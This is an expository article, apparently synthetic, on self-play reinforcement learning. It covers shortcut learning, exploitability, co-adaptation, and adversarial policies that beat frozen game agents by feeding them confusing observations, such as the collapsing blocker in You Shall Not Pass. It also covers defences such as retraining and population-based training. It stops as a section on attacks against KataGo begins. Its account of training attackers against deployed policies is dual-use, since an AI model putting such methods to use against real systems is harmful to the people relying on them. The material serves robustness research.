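# Competitive self-play as a way to find and repair generalisation failures in learned policies

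## Learned policies, how they fail in new situations, and how self-play trains them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, finds out by trial and error which actions pay. The agent acts in some environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a stretch of road. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the designer has chosen as a measure of success. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total reward, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

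$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The expectation covers only the situations that training produces. A policy can score very well in those situations but lose most of its skill when something changes, which is called a generalisation failure. In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. This can expose such failures because an opponent rewarded for winning is also rewarded for finding the other side's weak points. How many it finds, and whether further training removes them, depends on details of the training that are easy to overlook.

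### Shortcuts

Many generalisation failures come from shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For a policy, a shortcut is a rule that earns reward in training because of a regularity that may not hold elsewhere.

The video game Pong provides a clear example of a learned policy that fails in a new situation. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to 21 points wins. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose choices a person can read as a decision tree over quantities like the distance between two objects. The tree for Pong made little use of the ball and instead placed the agent's paddle according to the height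 of the opponent's paddle. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the ball's height and the opponent's paddle height have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a steadier cue. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both their own agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. Heat maps of what the deep networks attended to had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible policy.

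*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared two scripted Pong opponents. Agents facing an opponent that always tracked the ball were often winning with the full 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. When the opponent tracked the ball only as it approached, the baseline agent could not get past 15 points in 10,000 iterations. The paper attributes the difference to agents using the opponent's paddle as a second indicator of where the ball was.

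A drop in score after a change to the game might only mean that the game got harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents trained on the normal game with DQN and PPO, two standard learning algorithms, went from winning by 19 and 18 points to losing by 15. The winning margin of an agent trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 points to 6, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Across 15 games with one modification each, ordinary human players improved on 13, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10.

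Once Delfosse and colleagues knew of the Pong shortcut, they fixed it by removing the opponent's paddle from the agent's inputs. The resulting agent played both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. But someone had to notice the shortcut first, and few policies are as easy to inspect as one for a game with three moving objects.

### Why a large network does not simply learn the right rule

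The networks in these experiments had ample capacity to represent "follow the ball", but nothing in training favoured it. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) formalises this difficulty. Two policies that behave alike on Ω, the set of situations that occur in training, score the same on the training objective. Unless the allowed rules are restricted, infinitely many of them agree with the correct rule on Ω and differ from it elsewhere. If training breaks such ties in favour of simpler rules, any shortcut simpler than the correct rule will beat it. The paper states explicitly that this proposition concerns which policies the objective can distinguish and does not show that real training must produce a shortcut.

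*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with the same score on held-out data from the training distribution often behave very differently once deployed, depending on arbitrary choices made during training.

Spare capacity can increase a network's errors on rare groups, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained image classifiers to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender and blond men are rare. Training gave extra weight to the rare groups. The smallest network could not memorise the exceptions, so it had to find features that worked for every group, and its error on the group it classified worst was 25.6%. The largest networks fitted every training photograph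 and had errors above 60% on their worst group, even as their average error improved. The researchers argue that a large network can use gender as a stand-in for hair colour and memorise the few exceptions, which takes less memorising than learning hair colour from a noisy signal. In their simulations, extra capacity did no harm when the groups were of equal size.

These models were classifiers, not policies, so the figures do not carry over, though the mechanism plausibly does. Capacity also does not always have the same effect. In the small synthetic transformers of *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), a one-layer model could learn either the shortcut or the true rule but not both, while a two-layer model could keep the shortcut in its first layer and learn the true rule in its second. Capacity makes room for a shortcut, but whether the shortcut keeps working depends on the training situations,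 which a capable opponent can change.

### The self-play loop

In its simplest form self-play runs as follows.

1. Start with a policy, often a network with random weights.
2. Copy it, and freeze the copy to serve as the opponent.
3. Play many games between the learner and the frozen copy, recording observations, actions and rewards.
4. Update the learner so that the actions that led to wins become more likely.
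5. Replace the frozen copy with the improved learner and go back to step 3.

When the two sides in self-play have different jobs, each needs its own policy. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes freezing one side while the other adapts to it, then swapping which side is frozen. In other set-ups, a single network controls every player at once.

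Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel, who coined the term "machine learning" in 1959, wrote a checkers program at IBM that improved by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, first trained a backgammon program on 400 recorded games, and it reached an intermediate level. His TD-Gammon (1992) learned from self-play and reached the level of a world-class human. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go using one self-play method.

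Part of the appeal is that the opponent improves as the agent does, which gives an automatic curriculum. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this matters with the Elo model, the rating system that chess uses. If $f(v)$ is the rating of player $v$, the probability that $v$ beats $w$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(f(v)-f(w))}}$$

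with $\alpha$ a positive constant. A learner improves by following the slope of this curve, and the slope is proportional to $P(1-P)$. For an even match that product is 0.25. For a learner that already wins 99 games in 100 it is about 0.01, so nearly all of the learning signal has gone. An opponent that is far too strong causes the same trouble from the other side. A recent copy of oneself is close to an even match at every stage.

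An agent can even learn to beat a particular opponent better by playing itself than by playing that opponent. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player card game in which an average player wins 25% of the time. An agent trained only against a rule-based player called Smart won 37.8% of its games against three Smarts. An agent trained only against its current self won 43.5% against the same opponents. Patwa guesses that because Smart is deterministic, games against it keep returning to the same small part of the game. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap deserves some caution.

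### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

To say how good a policy is against opponents nobody has tried yet takes some game theory. A zero-sum game is one in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Write $v(\pi,\mu)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ against policy $\mu$. The best response to $\pi$ is the opponent that scores highest against it, and so the one that makes $v(\pi,\mu)$ as low as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the same expected score $v^*$, the value of the game; if the game treats both players alike, $v^*$ is zero. An equilibrium policy comes with a guarantee, since it scores at least $v^*$ on average against anyone at all. Exploitability is the amount by which a policy falls short of that guarantee:

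$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\mu} v(\pi,\mu)$$

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the shortfall this way for each player and reports the average.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper beats the rock (50%), ties with the paper (25%) and loses to the scissors (25%), for an average score of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock against the same player averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who mixes the three moves equally has an exploitability of zero.

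Self-play on this game can start from a policy that always plays rock, with each new generation learning the best response to the latest copy.

| Generation | Policy | Score against the latest copy | Score against the copy before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | paper | +1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |

In a non-transitive game, A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. During self-play on such a game, each generation can beat the previous one decisively, yet the fourth is the same as the first and exploitability stays constant. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the basic self-play loop assumes transitivity, meaning that a policy which beats the latest copy also beats all the earlier ones. They prove that every symmetric game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and add that few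 games are purely one or the other. Self-play on a real game can therefore both improve a policy and cycle during the same run.

The usual remedy is to keep old copies as opponents. An equal mixture of generations 1 to 3 is exactly the equilibrium. This is the intuition behind fictitious self-play, where the learner faces a sample of its past versions, and behind the leagues of specialised opponents that later systems used. In Patwa's card game, however, a learner trained against saved earlier copies won 40.6% against Smart, slightly less than one trained against the current copy, perhaps because it had already stopped making many of the mistakes those copies could exploit.

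Nobody can compute exploitability for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and a best response has to take account of all of them. Timbers and colleagues use a substitute that much of the later work on adversaries also relies on. If the policy under test is held fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-player problem, so reinforcement learning can train an opponent against it. The fixed policy is called the victim and the opponent is called an adversarial policy. The adversary only needs to beat this victim and may otherwise play the game poorly. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, so even if it wins nothing, a better adversary might still succeed.

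A learned policy can lose much more to an adversary trained against it than to an ordinary opponent. Timbers and colleagues tested an agent trained by a common reinforcement learning method in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium, and about 2.2 a game to adversaries trained against it. By exact calculation, it was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random. Exploitability does not distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns, so Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training the adversary needed.

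### Strong in training, weak against strangers

An air hockey experiment shows that a score against one opponent can be misleading. In the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023, two simulated robot arms played 15-minute matches, and the organisers supplied a baseline controller to practise against. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent against the baseline alone. A second agent, with the same learning algorithm and rewards, trained against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents. The pool started with the baseline, and a new copy of the agent was added every 1,000 episodes. Over 20 matches, the baseline-only agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, while the self-play agent beat it by 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents played each other, the self-play agent won 14.3 to 0.7.

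The learning algorithm trains partly on sequences it generates with its own model of the game. Orsula had thought this might provide enough variety for an agent to cope with unfamiliar opponents, but it did not. The result is lopsided enough to be convincing even with only one agent of each kind. However, beating an over-specialised rival by a wide margin is weak evidence of how the self-play agent would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

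Self-play can produce over-specialisation too. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, built a two-player game on a 10 × 10 grid. Players paint the tiles they cross and can lock a tile permanently, and whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Two agents trained against each other with PPO. An earlier version had lost to random play because of five programming faults, which Singh repaired. After 8,000 episodes, the new agent won 73.5% of its games against a player choosing moves at random, but after 12,000 episodes it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout.

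Singh attributes this to co-adaptation, in which agents that train together fit each other's habits and lose competence against anyone else. Their steady 50% win rate against each other doesn't show that they are still competent, because two players who get better or worse at the same rate will always split their games. Singh describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow specialists, but it cannot be an equilibrium of the game if each player's aim is to win. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium player would win about half its games or more against every opponent, including a random one. The agent won only 21.6% of its games against a random opponent, so its exploitability is at least 28 percentage points of win rate, and no adversary had yet tried to exploit it more effectively than random moves do.

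To remedy this, Singh replaced the training partner with the random player in 20% of episodes. Ten new runs averaged 77.1% against the random player after 12,000 episodes, with individual runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. The effect is large for one extra line of code. However, the collapse was observed in a single run, and Singh tested the remedy against the same random player used in training. A held-out opponent, used only for testing, would have been more informative.

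The harm from co-adaptation seems to depend on how much the opponent matters. *PillagerBench* (2025) put a language-model agent through self-play in two Minecraft team contests, then tested it against built-in opponents. In the contest where the opponent's strategy matters a lot, the agent's average margin fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind over 20 episodes. In the other, where the teams interact little, its margin improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind over 15 episodes, because practice made its play more efficient against any opponent.

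### Exposed, repaired, and robust to fresh adversaries

Results like these support three different claims, and reports of adversarial training often slide from one to the next.

The weakest claim is that a policy has been shown to fail. One opponent or altered environment that makes it fail is enough to support this claim. Examples are the invisible paddle in Pong, the self-play agent in air hockey and the random player in Paint Wars. A search that finds no failure proves much less because, as with trained adversaries generally, a better search might still find one.

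Showing that a failure has been repaired requires changing the policy or its training and running the same test again. Delfosse and colleagues did this for Pong, and Singh did it for Paint Wars. Orsula's match compares two ways of training but leaves the beaten agent unchanged, so it does not test a repair.

Anyone who wants to rely on a repaired policy most needs evidence that the repair holds against fresh adversaries, meaning attackers trained after the defence is finished. A defender can learn to stop one particular attack and remain vulnerable to closely related ones, much as a player who switches from rock to scissors to beat paper then loses to rock. For Paint Wars, the test would be to freeze one of the ten repaired agents and train a new opponent against it for as long as the budget allows. A win rate of 77.1% against random moves is almost no help in predicting the result against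 that opponent.

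## Simulated wrestlers and footballers beaten by opponents that confuse them

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tried self-play on simulated bodies that can fall over, a problem that doesn't arise in board games or Pong. They built four contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, trained agents with PPO and published the resulting policies. Two years later, another group tested opponents against those policies and beat one of them with an opponent that never stood up.

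### Four contests between simulated bodies

The agents were either humanoids with 17 powered joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. In Run to Goal, two agents face each other and each tries to reach the far side first. In You Shall Not Pass, played on the same field, a blocker only has to stop a runner from reaching the far side. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or out of a ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. An agent generally gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. In Sumo, both wrestlers lost 1,000 points for a draw, so neither gained by stalling.

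A reward that comes only at the end of a contest is useless to a body that cannot yet stand, because random twitching almost never wins. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a second reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and then faded it out. The reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \alpha_t\, s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

where $s_t$ is the reward for basic skills, $R$ is the result of the contest and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the final step $T$ and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha_t$ reached zero after roughly the first 10 to 15% of training. When the researchers left the basic reward on throughout, the agents settled for collecting it. Wrestlers merely stood and drifted towards the centre of the ring, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained on the fading reward beat them comfortably.

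Competition also produced skills that the reward did not specify. Blockers raised a hand to bar the way, and runners learned to duck. Some wrestlers took a stable stance and used their heads to knock opponents over, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Kickers feinted left and right before shooting.

The choice of training opponent mattered a lot. When each agent always met the newest version of its rival, one side tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered, so the researchers drew opponents at random from earlier versions. To find out how far back to draw from, they trained four Sumo agents for each body and had them play each other. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. Draws are common, so the columns do not average 50%.

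| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| the latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| the most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| the most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| the whole of training | 35% | 50% |

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the difference between the humanoid and the ant comes from their earliest opponents. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, whereas an untrained ant on a small platform still obstructs its opponent.

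Training against older versions of opponents did not prevent over-specialisation. After very long runs, policies did well against the kind of opponent they had trained with but poorly against opponents from a run with a different random seed. To fix this, the researchers trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid wrestler from such a pool clearly beat the best one trained alone, but the pool made little difference for ants.

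The researchers also tested whether a wrestler's balance helped outside the ring. They removed the opponent, set the inputs that normally describe it to zero, and pushed the wrestler with wind, which it had never encountered in training. At the weakest force, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest force, three times as great, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler's skill did carry over to a new situation, but the walker is a rather weak baseline, since sumo rewards an agent for staying up while being shoved and walking practice does not. Wind is also a different test from an opponent, which looks for the push that works best.

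### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to look for that. Their attacker could play against a victim as often as it liked, but it had no access to the victim's network and could affect the victim's inputs only by moving its own body. The victim's policy stayed fixed, which is realistic for safety-critical systems because developers usually validate a model and then freeze it.

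As in the poker tests by Timbers and colleagues, freezing the victim leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. Suppose the game is in state $s$, the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$. The physics then gives a probability $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ for each next state $s'$. Because the victim always draws its action from the same policy $\pi_\nu$, the attacker can average over it:

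$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\,\right]$$

The attacker's reward changes in the same way, with $R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$ and $a_\nu$ again drawn from $\pi_\nu$. What remains is the standard problem of finding a policy $\pi_\alpha$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)\right]$$

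Because the victim no longer learns, it is effectively part of an environment whose dynamics stay fixed while the attacker trains. Gleave and colleagues trained attackers with PPO, rewarding wins and penalising losses and ties. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million steps used to train the victims. Training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

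In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of its games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal opponent. The attacker won by dropping to the ground in a contorted heap. The runner had a clear path but fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the attacker played as the goalkeeper and never stood up either.

In Sumo, a wrestler who lies down loses immediately, so the attacker knelt in the centre of the ring. One humanoid victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents won. These figures are for the best of five attackers trained against each victim, so a typical attacker would do somewhat worse.

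The two groups scored You Shall Not Pass differently. Under Bansal's rules, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen. Gleave and colleagues counted every failure by the runner as a win for the blocker. This looser rule alone may not explain the attacker's success, because the runner lost 1,000 points under either rule if it failed to cross, so it always had reason to learn how to pass a fallen blocker. But the original rule may well have made fallen blockers rare in the runner's later training, so the runner may have lost simply because it had never seen anything like this.

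### What goes wrong in the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of novelty with two other strange opponents, one that moved its joints at random and one that applied no force, leaving its body limp. In Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, both won less than 1% of games. Collapsing on the ground is therefore not enough to bring the runner down; the attacker has to collapse in a particular way, which it found by trial and error. In Kick and Defend, the random and limp goalkeepers won as many as 30 to 50% of games against some victims, so the evidence against novelty as the explanation is weaker there.

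Another test shows how the attack reaches the victim. The researchers blinded the runner to the blocker by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's inputs with fixed values from a typical starting position. They changed nothing else and did not retrain either side. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

| | Normal blocker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
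| Blinded runner | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent makes it do worse against a normal blocker but protects it almost completely against the attacker. So the attacker won by giving the runner observations that made it move badly, not by physically obstructing it.

The result also makes it impossible to rank the two runners, because which one is better depends entirely on the opponent. One might expect a game like this to be mostly transitive, since professional wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Gleave and colleagues take the result as a reason for caution about self-play, which relies on transitivity. The result also shows that the runner and its training partner had not reached an equilibrium despite hundreds of millions of training steps. At an equilibrium, no change of opponent could have reduced the runner's win rate, but this opponent cut it from 53% to 14%.

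The researchers also recorded activations in the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activations recorded against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations against other opponents were. Activations against the attacker were the least probable, but those against random opponents were almost as improbable, and random opponents hardly ever win at You Shall Not Pass. Abnormal activity therefore accompanies the failure but cannot fully explain it.

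Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when more of its inputs depend on the attacker's body. In Sumo, 24 numbers describe the position of a humanoid opponent's joints and 15 describe an ant's. The attack worked far less well between ants than between humanoids, but ants have four legs and are hard to topple, which could also explain the difference.

A later experiment distinguishes them better. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used a game called Simple Push, in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor has to work it out. At first their attackers could not outperform the normal opponents. The researchers then added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless tokens. The channel doesn't affect movement or the score, so an ideal player would ignore it. The attacks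 succeeded with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens but failed with 10. Extra inputs alone made the victim vulnerable, although in a game much simpler than wrestling.

### Retraining against the attacker

The obvious repair is to continue training the victim against the opponent that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this for the runner in You Shall Not Pass, and the attacker's win rate fell to around 10%. But the repaired runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against both the attacker and the normal blocker, kept more of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from just under half to 57%.

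The researchers then froze each repaired runner and ran the attack again. The new attackers won at least as often as the original had, but they did it by lying where they would trip the runner. They also beat the original runner, which had never trained against anything like them. Fine-tuning had stopped opponents from toppling the repaired runner from a distance but had not protected it from being tripped. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging and suggested that repeated rounds of attack and fine-tuning might protect against a range of attackers.

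In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) retrained victim and attacker in turn for ten rounds on four games, including You Shall Not Pass and a version of Pong, but never reached a stable pair of policies. They explain the difficulty with matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim favours tails, the best attacker always shows heads. Retraining then moves the victim to heads, the next attacker switches to tails, the victim follows, and the cycle continues. Ten rounds is not many, and the victims may still have improved without settling, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that later victims will be safer than earlier ones.

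### Training against many opponents at once

A victim that must cope with many opponents at once cannot just switch from one narrow habit to another. Czempin and Gleave tested this idea by training a protagonist against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents with the protagonist frozen and training the protagonist with all the opponents frozen. This is a simple form of population-based training, without the specialised exploiters of the StarCraft leagues. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist, so the procedure used $n+1$ times as much computing as training a single agent for that number of steps.

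After training, the researchers froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it. They measured robustness by the number of steps an adversary needed to outperform the protagonist. This measure suits a defender who can limit how often outsiders play against the system, for instance through an interface that restricts requests. However, it only measures delay, and an adversary that needs 30 million steps still learns to beat the protagonist.

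The experiments used only two games, both with far fewer inputs than humanoid wrestling: Simple Push with its token channel, and Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Laser Tag, adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to outperform victims trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million. Against victims trained with a population of 80, adversaries needed almost twice as many steps, but training those victims took 81 times as much computing as self-play.

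In Laser Tag, adversaries trained for up to 50 million steps eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, average attack performance got worse after about 20 million steps, so plain self-play looks safer than population training at the end of the training budget. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable attacker training, and a different attack algorithm might well reverse the order. The self-play victims also varied widely in how easy they were to beat.

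In Simple Push the defence needed less compute and worked better. Two opponents were enough, and populations of 4, 8 or 16 gave no noticeable improvement. Adversaries outperformed the victim only after training for at least as many steps as it had, and even with twice as many their advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the necessary population depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows. If so, the compute needed for a humanoid body could be anywhere between modest and prohibitive, and their experiments cannot narrow that range.

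### What an equilibrium guarantee covers

PATROL, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, aims directly at a Nash equilibrium. It keeps $K$ policies for each side. In every round, each policy trains with PPO against whichever policy in the other side's pool does best against it. Let $V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's expected score. Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training converges to a pair $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ with

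$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)-\varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)+\varepsilon$$

for every possible $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right-hand inequality is the defence. Whatever opponent $\pi_2$ an attacker comes up with, the first player scores at most $\varepsilon$ less than it does against its own training partner. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating $V$ with a neural network and shrinks as the number of training games grows.

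The theorem guarantees a minimum score, but that minimum can be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for one of the two sides won only 24% of its games against its own partner, so the theorem guarantees that side a win rate of only about 24%. Guo and colleagues state that they cannot promise any particular figure.

The proof also requires $K$ to be large enough for the pool to include the strongest possible opponent. The main experiments used $K=2$, or two policies per side, so the strongest opponent in the pool was only the better of two. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the agents that Guo and colleagues trained, and the evidence that those agents are robust comes from the attacks they withstood.

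That evidence is fairly good. The researchers froze the trained policies and trained new attackers against them in six games, including the humanoid and ant contests, using Gleave's method and another that also rewards the attacker for changing what the victim does. Attackers did worse against PATROL's policies than against self-play policies, except in Sumo between ants, where the two training methods were hard to tell apart. On average, they were also weaker opponents than the victim's own training partner. The same attacks beat self-play policies under the same settings, so they probably didn't fail against PATROL's policies just because the attacks were weak. Training with PATROL took less than twice as long as self-play (41.5 hours against 24 for You Shall Not Pass).

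The theorem assumes two players who move simultaneously and whose interests are directly opposed. It does not hold for games played in turns, such as poker or Go, where attackers have beaten even superhuman programs. It also does not cover third parties. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that belonged to neither side of a StarCraft II battle and never engaged the victims directly. The bystanders still cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96% on four maps.

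### Humanoid robots in 2026

Self-play has since produced policies for physical robots. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the robotics company Skild AI's account of its own work, describes a humanoid that learned football with scoring as its only objective. The policy played recent versions of itself in simulation for the equivalent of 140 years. It learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, and the company then transferred it to a physical robot for a match. Skild AI gives no win rates and does not mention any opponents trained to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

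Robot football also has an established competition. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) announces the first full-sized match between two teams of eleven humanoid robots, on 5 July 2026. But an ordinary match tests exploitability only weakly, because the opposing team has not had millions of games against a frozen copy of its rival to find a weakness.

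In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a boxing policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and ran it on two real robots. Instead of controlling the joints directly, the policy chooses among movements that a second network has learned from recordings of professional boxers. This keeps the robot from falling over while the policy learns tactics. In simulation it won 76% of bouts against a version trained only against its latest opponent and 69% against one trained on a sample of past opponents. All the opponents in these tests were the researchers' own comparison systems. The researchers did not freeze the finished policy and train an attacker against it.

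*X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) brings something closer to an attacker into training. The method keeps a population of boxing policies, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new policy as an approximate best response to that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. The resulting policies won 97.6% of more than 16,000 simulated bouts against the best earlier method. The margin is impressive, but it is over only one rival, and Orsula's air hockey agents had already shown that a lopsided score can easily come from the rival's narrowness.

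No one appears to have tested a humanoid self-play system against an opponent trained to beat its frozen policy. *Keep on Going* (2025) comes closest, with an attacker that learns when to disturb a humanoid controller's sensor readings and motor commands, but an opponent in a ring could not access these. There is some reason to expect boxing robots to hold up better than Gleave's runner did. The policy of Liu and colleagues receives only 15 numbers about its opponent's position, as many as the sumo ants did, and a boxer that collapses loses the bout under the rules that Yin and colleagues used. But wrestlers in Sumo got round a similar rule by kneeling. A test in simulation would probably not need much computing power, since Yin and colleagues trained their boxers on a single graphics card.

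## Superhuman Go programs and the attacks that keep beating them

The runners and wrestlers that Gleave and colleagues attacked were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from mediocre training. Go allows a better test because the best programs trained by self-play are far stronger than any human. Go also favours the defender, because an attacker can only place stones or pass. If great skill protects a policy against exploitation in any setting, it should do so in Go.

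### Go, and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Go players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it and dead if its owner can't save it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

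KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with search. The network's main outputs are a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position (the value). Without search, the 2022 version played about as well as a top-100 European player.

The search makes it much stronger. KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations, and each visit adds one position to the tree. A visit starts at the current position and steps forward move by move until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages for all the moves that led there. In the standard version of this search, the program steps forward from a position $s$ by taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

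$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gives to the move, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the total for the position, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that look plausible to the network and that the search has rarely tried.

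*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits a move. During self-play, the network learns to pick the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winner. Search can correct many of the network's mistakes, but the move probabilities $P$ and the value estimates $Q$ both come from the network. If the network misjudges a kind of position until the very end, search can reveal the mistake only by looking almost that far ahead.

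### An attacker that searches with the victim's network

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, as Gleave's group had done with the simulated wrestlers. The attackers could give the victim's network any position and read its output, but could not see its weights.

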